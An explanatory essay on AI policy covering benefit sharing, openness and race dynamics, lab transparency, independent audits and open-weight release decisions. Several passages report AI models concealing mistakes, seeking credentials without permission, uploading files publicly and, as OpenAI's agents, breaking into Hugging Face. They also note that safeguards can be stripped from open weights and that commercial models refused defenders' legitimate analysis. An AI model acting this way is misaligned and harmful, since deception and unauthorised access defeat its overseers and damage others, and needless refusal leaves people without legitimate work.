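GovAI's summary of the report adds that leading states could offer access only to countries that adopt common safety standards, and that sharing could make losing a race seem less bad. The 2013 race model gives an idea of how much the second effect might matter, because a believable promise to share lowers the enmity between teams. With two teams and a maximum capability of 1.5, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.75 in the model cuts the risk of disaster from 25% to zero if nobody knows any team's capability, from 50% to 43% if each team knows only its own, and from 52% to 42% if everything is public.

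A promise to share the gains from AI is hard to make believable, because a state with a decisive lead could stop sharing at any time, and its rival knows this. Handing over assets in advance, such as shares in the leading companies or data centres on the rival's territory, would help. But the more useful these assets are to the rival, the more they help it catch up, which tightens the race. Money also does little to reassure a government that mainly fears military domination. I expect benefit sharing to be much better at gaining the support of countries that could never have won the race than at restraining the two that might.

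Several proposals use shared benefits as an incentive for countries to accept limits on AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would buy or develop AI systems and distribute them to countries without their own. States might have to accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI to join. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) includes an article on sharing the benefits of safe AI, but it commits states only to collaborate in good faith on "effective measures". A country asked to give up advanced AI would want to know how much it would get, from whom, and what would happen if the benefits stopped.

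#### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, is the usual precedent. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and other members promised to help them with it. The five recognised nuclear powers also promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Nearly every country joined, and far fewer have built nuclear weapons than many experts feared in the 1960s.

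It is hard to know how much of that success came from the sharing. American security guarantees gave Germany and Japan a strong reason not to build nuclear weapons, whatever help they got with reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency's fund for technical cooperation, which pays for projects in medicine, farming and energy, receives roughly €100 million a year worldwide. That is probably too little to explain much of so many countries' restraint. States without nuclear weapons have also complained for decades that the nuclear powers have not kept their promise to disarm.

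Civilian nuclear assistance has sometimes led to weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the reactor deal predated the treaty's inspections. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) found that countries that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. The assistance didn't necessarily cause those programmes, because some countries may have asked for it when they already wanted a bomb, but that also meant suppliers couldn't assume a request for civilian help was peaceful.

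AI poses the same problem, but a provider can keep more control over a model than Canada had over its reactor. If a country uses the model through a remote connection, the provider can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and end the service, whereas Canada couldn't take its reactor back. Misuse of AI is harder to check for, though, because a general model that helps design medicines may also help design a pathogen, and there is no equivalent of weighing reactor fuel to see whether any is missing. Publishing the model's weights spreads the benefits furthest, but the provider permanently loses control of the model.

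The control that makes remote access safer also lets a supplier threaten to cut off its customers. A government whose hospitals and tax offices run on American models would find it hard to vote against the United States at the United Nations. Dennis and colleagues list coercion as one of five general problems with benefit sharing, which may also be unnecessary, impossible to agree on, dangerous, or in conflict with the strategic aims of leading states. Recipients could protect themselves from coercion by contracting with suppliers in several countries, or by having an international body decide when a supplier may cut off access.

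Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with low-risk measures, such as basic digital infrastructure and AI applications for development goals, while governments discuss more ambitious schemes. This is sensible development policy, but it gives a country little reason to accept limits on its own AI, since it would probably receive this kind of aid anyway.

### Whether growth and existing welfare would be enough

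A sceptic can accept all of this and still think that no new scheme is necessary. Earlier waves of automation also destroyed jobs, and people ended up richer. According to UA.News, Goldman Sachs analysts estimate that AI could displace 6% to 7% of American jobs during its adoption while also creating new ones. That is about 10 million jobs, or about 90,000 a month if adoption took ten years. By comparison, American employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026 alone. Unemployment insurance, retraining and ordinary hiring could probably cope with the losses from AI, although these would be very painful in places that depend on one kind of office work.

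Growth also helps the public finances. In the invented country above, 14% more output makes up for the tax revenue lost when the workers' share of income falls from 60% to 40%, and an AI boom large enough to cause that fall would surely produce more growth than that. Korinek and Lockwood themselves think that existing tax systems may be fairly well placed to cope. Many countries already have large taxes on spending, and corporate income tax could become the basis of a tax on AI capital. A government with such taxes can raise their rates instead of building a new system.

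This is a good argument against heavy new taxes today, but a weaker one against measures that take effect only if they turn out to be necessary. A wealth fund grows large only if the companies it owns do, and a windfall clause takes nothing from a company with ordinary profits. Existing welfare is also designed for a society in which most people work most of the time. Payroll taxes pay for much of it, and unemployment benefits run out after some months because lawmakers expect people to find another job. More revenue doesn't help a person whose benefits have ended unless lawmakers change those rules, and voters whose labour nobody needs may have less power to demand that change.

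The sceptic's case is least convincing when it comes to sharing gains between countries. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) distinguishes benefits that spread passively through markets from those shared deliberately. Markets spread software quickly, and cheap AI could help a clinic with no doctor more than it helps a hospital in Boston. But a country that earns its living from call centres or bookkeeping for foreign companies may lose that income to AI, and it has no claim on the taxes that AI companies pay elsewhere. Dennis and colleagues note that, at the present rate of improvement, about 590 million people will still be in extreme poverty in 2030, and no existing welfare system entitles them to a share of the income from AI in another country.

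## Weighing what openness does to competition and control

Publishing AI research is the cheapest way to share it. A company that publishes an algorithm can still use it, and each additional user costs no more than the first. But the company can't stop its closest rival from using the algorithm too. What the company publishes affects both how widely openness spreads the gains from AI and how much closer it makes the race.

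### What a developer can be open about

No AI developer is completely open. Bostrom points out that a laboratory could let outsiders listen to its research meetings through always-on webcams, and even the most open developers of 2016 were much less open than that. A developer can decide separately whether to share each thing it could share.

| What a developer could share | What a rival gains | What others gain |
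|---|---|---|
| Papers | Ideas, though it may struggle to reproduce the results | Science to check and build on |
| Code | Months of engineering work | Tools, and a chance to find faults |
| Data | Training material, often useful for only one application | Evidence of what went into the model |
| Weights | A finished model without the cost of training it | A model to run, study and change |
| Safety methods | Precautions that cost it less | Safer systems from everyone who uses the methods |
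| Capabilities and forecasts | Knowledge of how far ahead or behind it is | Time to prepare |
| Goals and internal rules | Reassurance, or grounds for distrust | A way to hold the developer to its word |

Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, separates technical information, such as papers, data and code, from strategic information, such as goals, forecasts and the membership of an ethics board. Strategic information helps the public supervise a project but does little to help a rival build anything. She thinks papers and data are safer to share than code, because a team with only the paper still has a lot of difficult tuning to do.

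She also suggests publishing part of the code. A developer could reveal the objective function, which defines what a system is designed to achieve, and withhold the code that makes the system good at achieving it. Outsiders would learn less from this today than she hoped, because language models learn much of their behaviour from examples and rewards, and nobody can tell from the objective alone what a model has learned.

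A single policy for everything on the list would therefore be wrong for some items. A company that published everything to reassure the public about its goals would also give rivals its code. Keeping everything secret would withhold safety methods that could protect people from competitors' mistakes.

### Why openness probably helps at first

Bostrom first circulated his analysis as a technical report in 2016 and published it in the journal *Global Policy* in 2017. He argues that in the short term, more people will use an algorithm if it is free, and that most uses are good. He mentions self-driving vehicles, which could eventually greatly reduce the 1.2 million deaths in road accidents each year. He expected the immediate effect of more openness to be small because so much AI research was already public.

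Over a few years, openness might also reduce investment, since a company earns less from an idea that competitors can copy. But several incentives to invest would remain. Copying takes time, so the inventor has a head start. A company can give away software and sell support for it. Researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, so openness helps employers recruit them.

Bostrom thinks the effect of openness on the speed of research depends on whether companies choose it or are required to adopt it. One company's voluntary openness probably speeds up research, because its competitors can still profit from their own ideas. A law that made every company publish might slow research down by removing that profit. Even voluntary openness could lower growth, as in an economic model he cites in which donated research displaces too much commercial research.

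He concluded that almost any additional openness was desirable in the near term, with exceptions such as code for autonomous weapons. That was reasonable in 2016, when the best AI systems could do little harm no matter who used them. The exceptions cover far more now that general models can find security flaws in software.

### How openness narrows the lead

Bostrom expects that in the long term openness may speed up AI development, make the race closer, and let more people take part in or supervise the work.

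Faster development leaves less time to solve the control problem. Safety research would speed up too, but probably by less, because safety researchers already publish most of their work. But advanced AI might also arrive in time to prevent some other catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic. Bostrom gives these arguments little weight, because he doubts that slightly more openness would change the speed of development much.

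He is more worried about a closer race. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the front. Suppose a developer needs six months to build and test a control method after the rest of its system is ready. With a nine-month lead, it can do the work and still finish first. If openness has cut its lead to two months, it will finish four months behind.

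The number of competitors also matters, because only one of them has to be reckless. If, for illustration, each has a 10% chance of being willing to go ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one will do so is 27% with three competitors and 88% with twenty.

A narrow lead also makes it hard for a developer to accept a safer but weaker system. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer far ahead of its rivals could use the slow version while it looked for a better method or negotiated an agreement to keep others from launching the fast one. A developer with a rival just behind it would lose its lead by using the slow version.

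This argument supports letting a careful developer keep its lead, but secrecy protects a careless developer's lead equally well. The argument also assumes that the control problem is still unsolved late in the race. If researchers had solved it years earlier and every developer could use the solution with little expense or delay, nobody would need to pause and a close race would be much less dangerous.

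#### Capture by a small group

A close race makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise advanced AI. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI, saying that the best defence was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI".

Bostrom accepts that openness would make a monopoly less likely but doubts that this is good on balance. If AI makes it cheap to engineer a destructive organism while protection stays expensive, somebody will probably release one eventually, and each additional holder of the technology makes that more likely. Preventing a release may require what he calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making body at the highest level. Openness makes a singleton less likely, whether it would be a dictatorship or an agreement in which every country has a say.

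Musk's defence also relies on many AI systems keeping each other in check. Bostrom replies that developers who share code may build systems with the same flaw, and those systems would then fail together. Rivalry among AI systems also would not necessarily protect people, since competition among early humans did not protect the other hominid species.

#### More people watching

Wider participation is the best long-term argument for openness. Bostrom thinks developers can fool themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities, because a system that lacks an ability fails visibly. Outsiders can correct that optimism, and those who volunteer may care more about the public good than employees do. He adds that an unusually responsible group might be better off without outside help, but that most groups will think they are unusually responsible.

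Outsiders need access to a system to test it, but that doesn't require giving everyone access. Much of the benefit of outside testing is therefore available without narrowing the lead.

### Present people and future people

Bostrom's conclusion depends on whose welfare counts. Almost 1% of the people now alive die each year. If superintelligence could greatly extend life, getting it a year earlier would let about 1% more of these people benefit. If the haste also raised the risk of extinction by one percentage point, the expected loss would be about 1% of these people. For someone who cares only about people alive today, the year gained and the added risk roughly cancel out.

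The answer changes if future generations count equally. If civilisation could last a million years, a year's delay would lose about a millionth of the future, while an extra percentage point of extinction risk would lose a hundredth of it on average, or 10,000 times as much. On this view, a small gain in safety is worth a long delay.

People alive today also have a reason to prefer wide ownership, since extra money matters less to someone who is already rich. They should much prefer a guaranteed thousandth of an enormous fortune to a one-in-a-thousand chance of all of it. Bostrom therefore finds a close race easier to defend if present people have priority, but he thinks the lost chance to pause matters more if all generations count equally.

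These calculations need an estimate of how much openness adds to the risk, which nobody has. They also assume that superintelligence, if it goes well, would help nearly everyone alive. Whatever a person thinks about future generations, they have less reason to want superintelligence early if they expect its owners to keep the benefits.

### Secrecy and the size of a group

Openness affects who wins the race as well as how close it is. Bostrom illustrates this with a model that he calls too simple to be realistic. Building advanced AI takes k key ideas, and each researcher independently finds each idea at a rate of r per year. In y years, a lone researcher has a probability p = 1 − e^(−ry) of finding any particular idea, while a group of n researchers who share everything has a probability q = 1 − e^(−rny). The group is therefore (q/p)ᵏ times as likely as the lone researcher to find all k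 ideas.

If ry is 0.1, the lone researcher finds each idea with probability 0.095 and a group of ten finds it with probability 0.632.

| Ideas needed (k) | Lone researcher succeeds | Group of ten succeeds | Group's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% | 6.6 times |
| 2 | 0.9% | 40% | 44 times |
| 3 | 0.09% | 25% | about 290 times |

When only one idea is missing, the group's advantage is less than tenfold, because several members may find the same idea. When three are missing, the lone researcher has to find all of them alone, while the group can combine its members' discoveries.

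In a closed field, each competitor must find every idea itself, whereas in an open field it can read most of them in journals and the winner is whoever adds the last one. If a lone researcher and a group of ten race until one of them finishes, the lone researcher wins one time in eleven when a single idea is missing, but less than one time in a hundred when each side must find three ideas. Closed research therefore favours large groups. It also wastes effort, because ten people working separately in secret have less than a 1% chance that any of them will find all three ideas, compared with 25% if they work together.

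How well openness prevents a small group from taking control of AI depends on what limits progress. Openness makes it harder for anyone to get far ahead, but if the last step is an idea that runs on ordinary hardware, openness also gives a small, unknown group a better chance of getting there first. If the main constraint is computing power, the outcome depends on who owns the data centres, even when the algorithms are free. The owners are mostly large companies and governments, which already have power and are easier to watch than a small, unknown group.

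The model also leaves out employees who carry ideas to competitors, and the meetings and management that slow big organisations down. Its n can now include AI agents as well as people. Anthropic says that about 30,000 AI agents are doing research and engineering inside the company at any time, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*. If each agent does even a fraction of a researcher's work, a company can increase n by buying chips, and secrecy then favours the company with the most chips.

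### When a published finding helps defenders

Publication can do harm in ways other than encouraging a race. A published method may help criminals, but it may also help people protect themselves from criminals. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask which effect is likely to be larger.

They wrote after an argument about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI held back the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied with arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish the flaws they find after giving the software's maker time to fix them. The critics said that attackers would build such a model anyway and that defenders needed it to prepare. Two master's students at Brown University made and published their own version to show that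 holding back was futile.

Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to make it themselves, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". If ten of 100 would-be attackers could make a discovery alone and sixty couldn't use it even with the paper, the paper helps the other thirty. Easy-to-use code might let forty of the sixty use the discovery too. Published weights help attackers who could run a model but couldn't pay to train one.

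Publication helps defenders most when they didn't already know of the danger, a fix exists, and the fix can spread easily. Software generally meets all three conditions. A programmer can often write a patch in weeks, and millions of computers install it automatically. The design of a uranium centrifuge, by contrast, doesn't help anyone build better shelters against a nuclear attack.

Many misuses of AI exploit human habits that a software patch can't change. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. People recognise each other by voice, and giving that up would be a considerable loss. Software might detect the fake, but this would mean monitoring ordinary calls and putting up with false alarms. Attackers can also adapt. When the developers of Grover, a model that writes fake news, used a detector to filter its articles, the ones that got through were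 harder to detect.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will worsen misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They reject the excuse that someone else would soon publish the same thing, because every researcher could use it. They argue that a researcher should instead ask which decision the whole field ought to make.

This list of things to check includes no measurements and deliberately leaves out economic benefits and the race between developers. A paper on training models more cheaply might pass the test for misuse and still help a careless competitor catch up.

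The framework does explain why a head start for defenders suits some dangers better than others. According to Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026), Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can uncover serious security flaws, only to a small group of organisations in 2026 so that defenders could prepare. Software owners can patch many of their programs within weeks, but the same delay for a voice-cloning system would achieve much less.

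### What the leading laboratories publish now

In 2016 Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest AI research at conferences. By April 2025 Google DeepMind was delaying some papers by six months and requiring several approvals before publication, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025).

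Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind held back work that showed Google's own models performing worse, and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Suppressing results like these does little to protect inventions. It protects a company's reputation or avoids a quarrel, and it deprives outsiders of information they need to judge safety. This matters because companies have an outsized influence on safety research, as *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found by counting citations.

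Bostrom's point about recruitment suggests that secrecy should make it harder for a company to hire and keep staff. DeepMind now hires about two researchers and advanced engineers for each one who leaves, down from roughly twelve, and Fortune (2026) reports that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. But a quarter of those who left went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, which also keep much of their work secret. Pay, or the wish to work at the company that seems to be winning, could explain the decline equally well.

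Developers also disclose less about finished models. Of 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without training code and only four were fully open source, according to Fudan University's summary of Stanford's AI Index. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the most capable systems are the least transparent, although the number of AI publications is still growing.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives the major developers an average of about 41 points out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. The fall since 2024 is probably real but smaller than it looks, because the 2025 edition included new questions and covered some companies for the first time, and because companies that put more effort into answering score higher.

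Outsiders may not know which models exist. More than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than those they have released, according to the Ukrainian outlet Inshe TV. The companies are debating whether to stop releasing their best models and use them only internally. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that, of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view, half expected laboratories to keep models that can do AI research in-house, and only 20% expected a public release. An unreleased model cannot help a criminal unless someone steals it, but it can help its owner pull further ahead while nobody outside tests it.

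At the same time, the two companies have become more open about dangers. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six previously unreported incidents, including cases where its models concealed mistakes, sought credentials without permission or uploaded files to the public internet. Scripps News notes that the disclosure was voluntary, because the industry has no common standard for it.

In November, OpenAI published perplexity scores as a possible measure for pacing AI development. Laboratories usually guard such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* acknowledges that the figures show competitors where the company stands, but says shared safety measures are more urgent. A rival can learn from the scores how far behind it is, but not how to catch up. The formal models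 suggest that even this knowledge can encourage haste in a close race. OpenAI measured the scores on its own private code, so nobody else can check them.

Keeping methods secret while being open about incidents and capabilities is close to what Bostrom recommended for the late stages of development. But the companies have commercial reasons for the secrecy, and they can stop disclosing incidents and capabilities whenever the disclosures become embarrassing.

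### Telling auditors what rivals may not know

Developers can partly avoid the conflict between scrutiny and competition by choosing who receives the information. Bostrom favours letting outsiders supervise a project's plans and contribute to its safety work, and suggests that a trusted neutral body could monitor progress at several organisations. An auditor could examine an unreleased model, its training records and the company's security without revealing any of this to a competitor. A regulator who sees the same evidence from every company can also compare them, which no company can do itself.

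The difficulty is deciding what the auditor may publish. As recently as 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Both companies had publicly promised evaluators independence the month before. Anthropic said the sources' account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it removes only confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it has made major redactions.

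Companies reasonably worry that an evaluator who works at one laboratory and then another could carry valuable ideas between them, even unintentionally. Possible safeguards include having company staff accompany evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at the same time. However, the same facts may reveal both how dangerous a model is and how the company built it, so a company that makes its own redactions can remove evidence of danger along with its secrets.

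The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much depended on OpenAI's cooperation. METR and Redwood Research, two safety nonprofits, had planned to spend two days at the company. They needed six days over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They stood by their findings and said the redactions and edits had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they admitted that some of their decisions about the report were influenced by a fear of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators.

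A law could remove much of that pressure by giving evaluators a right of access and letting a regulator, not the company, settle disputes over redactions. The regulator would receive the full report. The public would receive the conclusions, the reasons for them and a description of anything removed. Every developer would receive the details of incidents and safety methods.

Such a law would create a new risk, because the government would know which company to take over if it wanted the most capable model. Bostrom expects openness about capabilities to make nationalisation more likely. Regulators could also leak companies' secrets, and foreign spies could steal secrets from regulators as well as from the companies. Regulators could limit the damage by inspecting weights and code on the company's premises and keeping only their findings.

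## Deciding whether to release a model's weights

A regulator can inspect an unpublished model on the company's premises because the company still controls the weights. Once the company publishes them, anyone can examine the model, and the company can never take it back.

### What a release makes possible and what it makes permanent

People who have a model's weights can run it on their own computers, so no provider can raise the price or cut off their access. A hospital can use the model on patient records without sending the records to another company, and a clinic can use it without an internet connection. Researchers can study how it works inside, and programmers can train it further in a language its developer neglected.

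Hugging Face needed that independence in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into its systems. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes how the company's staff used AI models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. They first tried commercial models over the internet, but these refused because the material contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis on their own machines with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI. The case shows that a provider's safeguards can obstruct a defender, though it doesn't show how often this happens.

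Not everyone who can download a model can run it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips. A small hospital would have to rent that equipment or wait for someone to make a smaller version.

The developer of an open-weight model can't see who uses it or close the account of someone who misuses it. The developer can publish a corrected version, but people who have built products on the old one may never switch. A licence that forbids certain uses is hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions the allegation that people in China used Meta's models for military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

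When the danger is unclear, a company has a reason to wait before releasing a model's weights, because it can't withdraw them afterwards. But the hospital and the researchers go without the model while the company waits.

### The options between closed and open

Commey compares four ways of releasing a model that could do both good and harm.

| Option | Who can use the model | What the developer still controls | Main drawback |
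|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Approved customers, over the internet | Monitoring, refusals, updates and withdrawal | The provider may see private data or refuse legitimate work |
| Early access for defenders, then open weights | Selected security teams, then everyone | Everything until the weights are public | The selected teams may be too few or too slow |
| Open weights with safeguards | Everyone with the hardware | Nothing, though the model refuses many harmful requests by default | Skilled users can remove the safeguards |
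| Open weights with few safeguards | Everyone with the hardware | Nothing | Misuse takes the least effort |

A developer can also let vetted researchers download the weights, or start with one option and switch to another later. OpenAI announced GPT-2 and published its largest version 264 days later. Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 on the day it announced the model, as DeepSeek did with DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI with gpt-oss. Moonshot offered hosted access to Kimi K3 immediately and published the weights eleven days later.

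Z.AI went more slowly with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The company says that security partners tested the model first, more people then got hosted access, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

### Working through the decision

The usual starting point is *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, which argues that a developer should judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already do without the model. For example, a model that gives dangerous instructions poses little marginal risk if anyone can find the same instructions with a search engine.

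Their framework has six steps: identify the threat, assess how much of that risk exists without open models, identify existing defences, look for evidence of additional risk from open models, assess how easily people could defend against it, and state the uncertainties. When they applied it to earlier studies of misuse, they found that most had not adequately shown what risk open models added.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026, keeps that comparison and adds a procedure for developers. Concordia AI is a social enterprise that works on AI safety. Z.AI publishes frontier open-weight models, so it has a commercial interest in rules that allow releases, but by co-publishing the framework it has also accepted that some models should stay unpublished.

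To illustrate the rest of the procedure, suppose a developer has trained a model that finds security flaws in hospital software and has to decide whether to publish the weights.

#### Name the capability

"Good at hacking" is too vague to assess. Finding a software flaw, using it to break into a hospital's network and writing a patch are different tasks, and a rival model may be able to do only one of them. The developer should say which task it is worried about and over what period.

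Before releasing a model's weights, a developer should also measure what the model can do after someone has altered it. A company with a closed model can test the system it sells, including the filters around it. But a skilled team may remove an open model's refusals and train it further on examples of attacks. Concordia AI and Z.AI conclude that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability than a closed one.

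#### Ask who already has a substitute

Users of released weights can be divided into four groups: ordinary people who run a model unmodified, skilled developers who can modify it on a single machine, professional teams that can retrain it fully, and organisations with resources comparable to those of the model's original developer. These groups affect one another. For example, a professional team can strip the safeguards and upload the modified model, which an ordinary user can then download.

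A state intelligence agency may already have a comparable model or be able to steal one, while a teenager probably has no such model and no way to steal one. Hospital security staff may or may not have access to one, depending on their budgets and on whether commercial models refuse their requests.

The best public evidence on substitutes is the lag between closed and open models. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, put the lag at about four months in 2026. Özcan and colleagues note that a 2024 Epoch AI report found a lag of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The UK AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Its internal tests between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

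Open models can also be much cheaper to use. Commey cites the institute's estimates that, at advertised prices, one long simulated cyberattack costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures cover only the model, and a real attacker also needs skilled people and a way to reach the target.

These lags measure how long an open model takes to match a closed one on a test. An attacker may need longer to put the model to use, or may steal an equivalent one sooner. The institute also based its findings about long attacks on only a few simulations, which it considers weaker evidence than its 70 narrower tasks.

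#### Estimate what release adds for each group

In Commey's model, each group obtains an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ per year, by building, buying, stealing or downloading one. The probability that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). Release makes a difference only if the group would otherwise have had no substitute, so the expected capability that release adds is q × e^(−λt), where q is the capability's full value to that group.

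Commey sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which means they would wait an average of about 13 and 17 months to get the capability another way. He assumes that casual attackers have almost no other way to get it.

| Time since the decision | Added for sophisticated attackers | Added for defenders | Added for casual attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 79% | 84% | Nearly 100% |
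| 1 year | 39% | 50% | Nearly 100% |
| 2 years | 15% | 25% | Nearly 100% |

After one year, release adds 39% of the capability's full value for sophisticated attackers and 50% for defenders, because without it a larger share of these attackers than of defenders would have found a substitute by then. Withholding the model therefore delays defenders more than it delays sophisticated attackers, who worry governments most.

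These percentages don't settle whether to release the model, because they don't measure how much good or harm each group would do with it. Suppose that, with the full capability, defenders could prevent $100 million of damage a year, while sophisticated attackers could cause $80 million and casual attackers $10 million. A year after release, defenders would be preventing about $50 million more damage a year than if the developer had withheld the model, and attackers would be causing about $41 million more. If casual attackers could cause $25 million, attackers would be causing about $56 million more in total, and withholding would be better. The developer must also count any permanent loss from being unable to recall the model.

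The rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. If defenders can find substitutes faster than attackers, the result reverses. With rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 82% for attackers and 22% for defenders at one year.

Commey's assumption about casual attackers also fits poorly with the evidence on open models. If other developers keep publishing models four to seven months behind the frontier, a casual attacker can wait and download one. An average wait of five and a half months means a rate of about 2.2 a year, so release would add only about 11% at one year, though still 58% at three months. On those figures, a single developer that withholds a frontier model delays casual attackers by a few months at most, and the value of that delay depends on what defenders do with it.

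Commey also gives a formula for the probability that selected defenders gain a head start, which requires them to put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate of µ per year, attackers find a substitute at a rate of λ per year, and the early-access period lasts τ years, the probability is µ/(µ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(µ + λ)τ)). Here µ does not stand for maximum capability, as it does in the race model.

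With µ at 2.5, defenders need about five months on average. If λ is 0.95, a three-month period succeeds 42% of the time and a one-year period 70%. An eleven-day period, the gap before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, would succeed about 7% of the time. When defenders are slow (µ = 0.5) and attackers are fast (λ = 4), a one-year period succeeds only 11% of the time. The developer of the model that finds flaws in hospital software should therefore find out how quickly hospitals install patches before choosing a publication date.

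#### Test whether the safeguards survive

Safeguards in an open model have to work without anyone monitoring how the model is used. Studies from 2025 and 2026 generally find that skilled users can remove safeguards that developers add after the main training, at a tiny fraction of the cost of building a model. Users may also weaken these safeguards by accident when they retrain a model on harmless material. Attempts to make a model forget dangerous knowledge often hide the knowledge without removing it.

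Developers have had more success leaving dangerous material out of the training data, because nobody can reactivate knowledge the model never acquired. A user can still supply the missing information in a prompt. The method also suits biology better than the hospital example, because a model that can find flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, which leaves no separate body of knowledge to exclude.

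A test of a model's safeguards should therefore include a serious attempt to remove them by people with access to the weights. The attempt may still miss methods invented after the weights are released, and the evaluation methods can make safeguards look more durable than they are.

Removable safeguards can still be worth having, because many casual users won't bother to remove them or won't know how. In Commey's illustrative baseline, safeguards prevent 62% of casual misuse and make defenders 13% less effective. A developer should measure both effects, since defenders will look for a model without safeguards if theirs refuses too much.

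#### Choose an option

Concordia AI and Z.AI sort models into three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for altered versions of the model, and the developer publishes the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer stages or restricts the release, for example by offering hosted access or limiting downloads to vetted researchers. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

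The zones help describe the decision, but placing a model in one takes judgment. Besides checking the framework's specific red lines for cyberattacks, biological weapons and other dangers, a reviewer must weigh the model's abilities, its likely users, the conditions of use and society's capacity to cope. Two careful reviewers could put the model in the hospital example in different zones. Soon after the US government began reviewing open models in 2023, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, made the related point that when the evidence is uncertain, people focus on the benefits or risks connected with what they already care about most, such as innovation, national security or the power of large companies.

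Commey's full model, which adds casual misuse, permanent losses and the wider benefits of openness, also doesn't establish which option is best. With his baseline numbers, early access for defenders does slightly better than open weights with safeguards, and much better than hosted access. The best early-access period is 1.72 years, but he warns against treating this as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed.

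He then tried 2,048 combinations of inputs. Open weights with safeguards came first in 44% of them, early access for defenders in 31%, hosted access in 18% and open weights with few safeguards in 7%. These percentages aren't the probabilities that each policy is right. Hosted access came first in 32% of cases when he widened the ranges of the inputs and in only 8% when he narrowed them.

The analytical model is most useful for identifying what a developer needs to find out. Hosted access works best when casual misuse would be severe and sophisticated attackers have few substitutes for the AI system. Open weights work better when many independent defenders would use the system well. If a hostile state already has an equivalent system, withholding this one doesn't weaken that state, so the case for withholding it depends on the risk of casual misuse and permanent losses.

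Comparing a new model with existing ones can also hide a gradual increase in danger, because each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 5%, each increase looks minor, but together they raise the risk by 63%. Developers therefore need to compare a new model with a fixed earlier baseline as well as with the latest open model.

#### Monitor what happens next

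A developer can't recall an open-weight model, but it can learn from how people use the model. It can examine altered versions on public platforms, collect reports of misuse and look for similar abuse of hosted models. Platforms such as Hugging Face can remove dangerous versions and check who downloads sensitive ones. Copies will remain elsewhere, so these measures mainly slow the spread of such versions.

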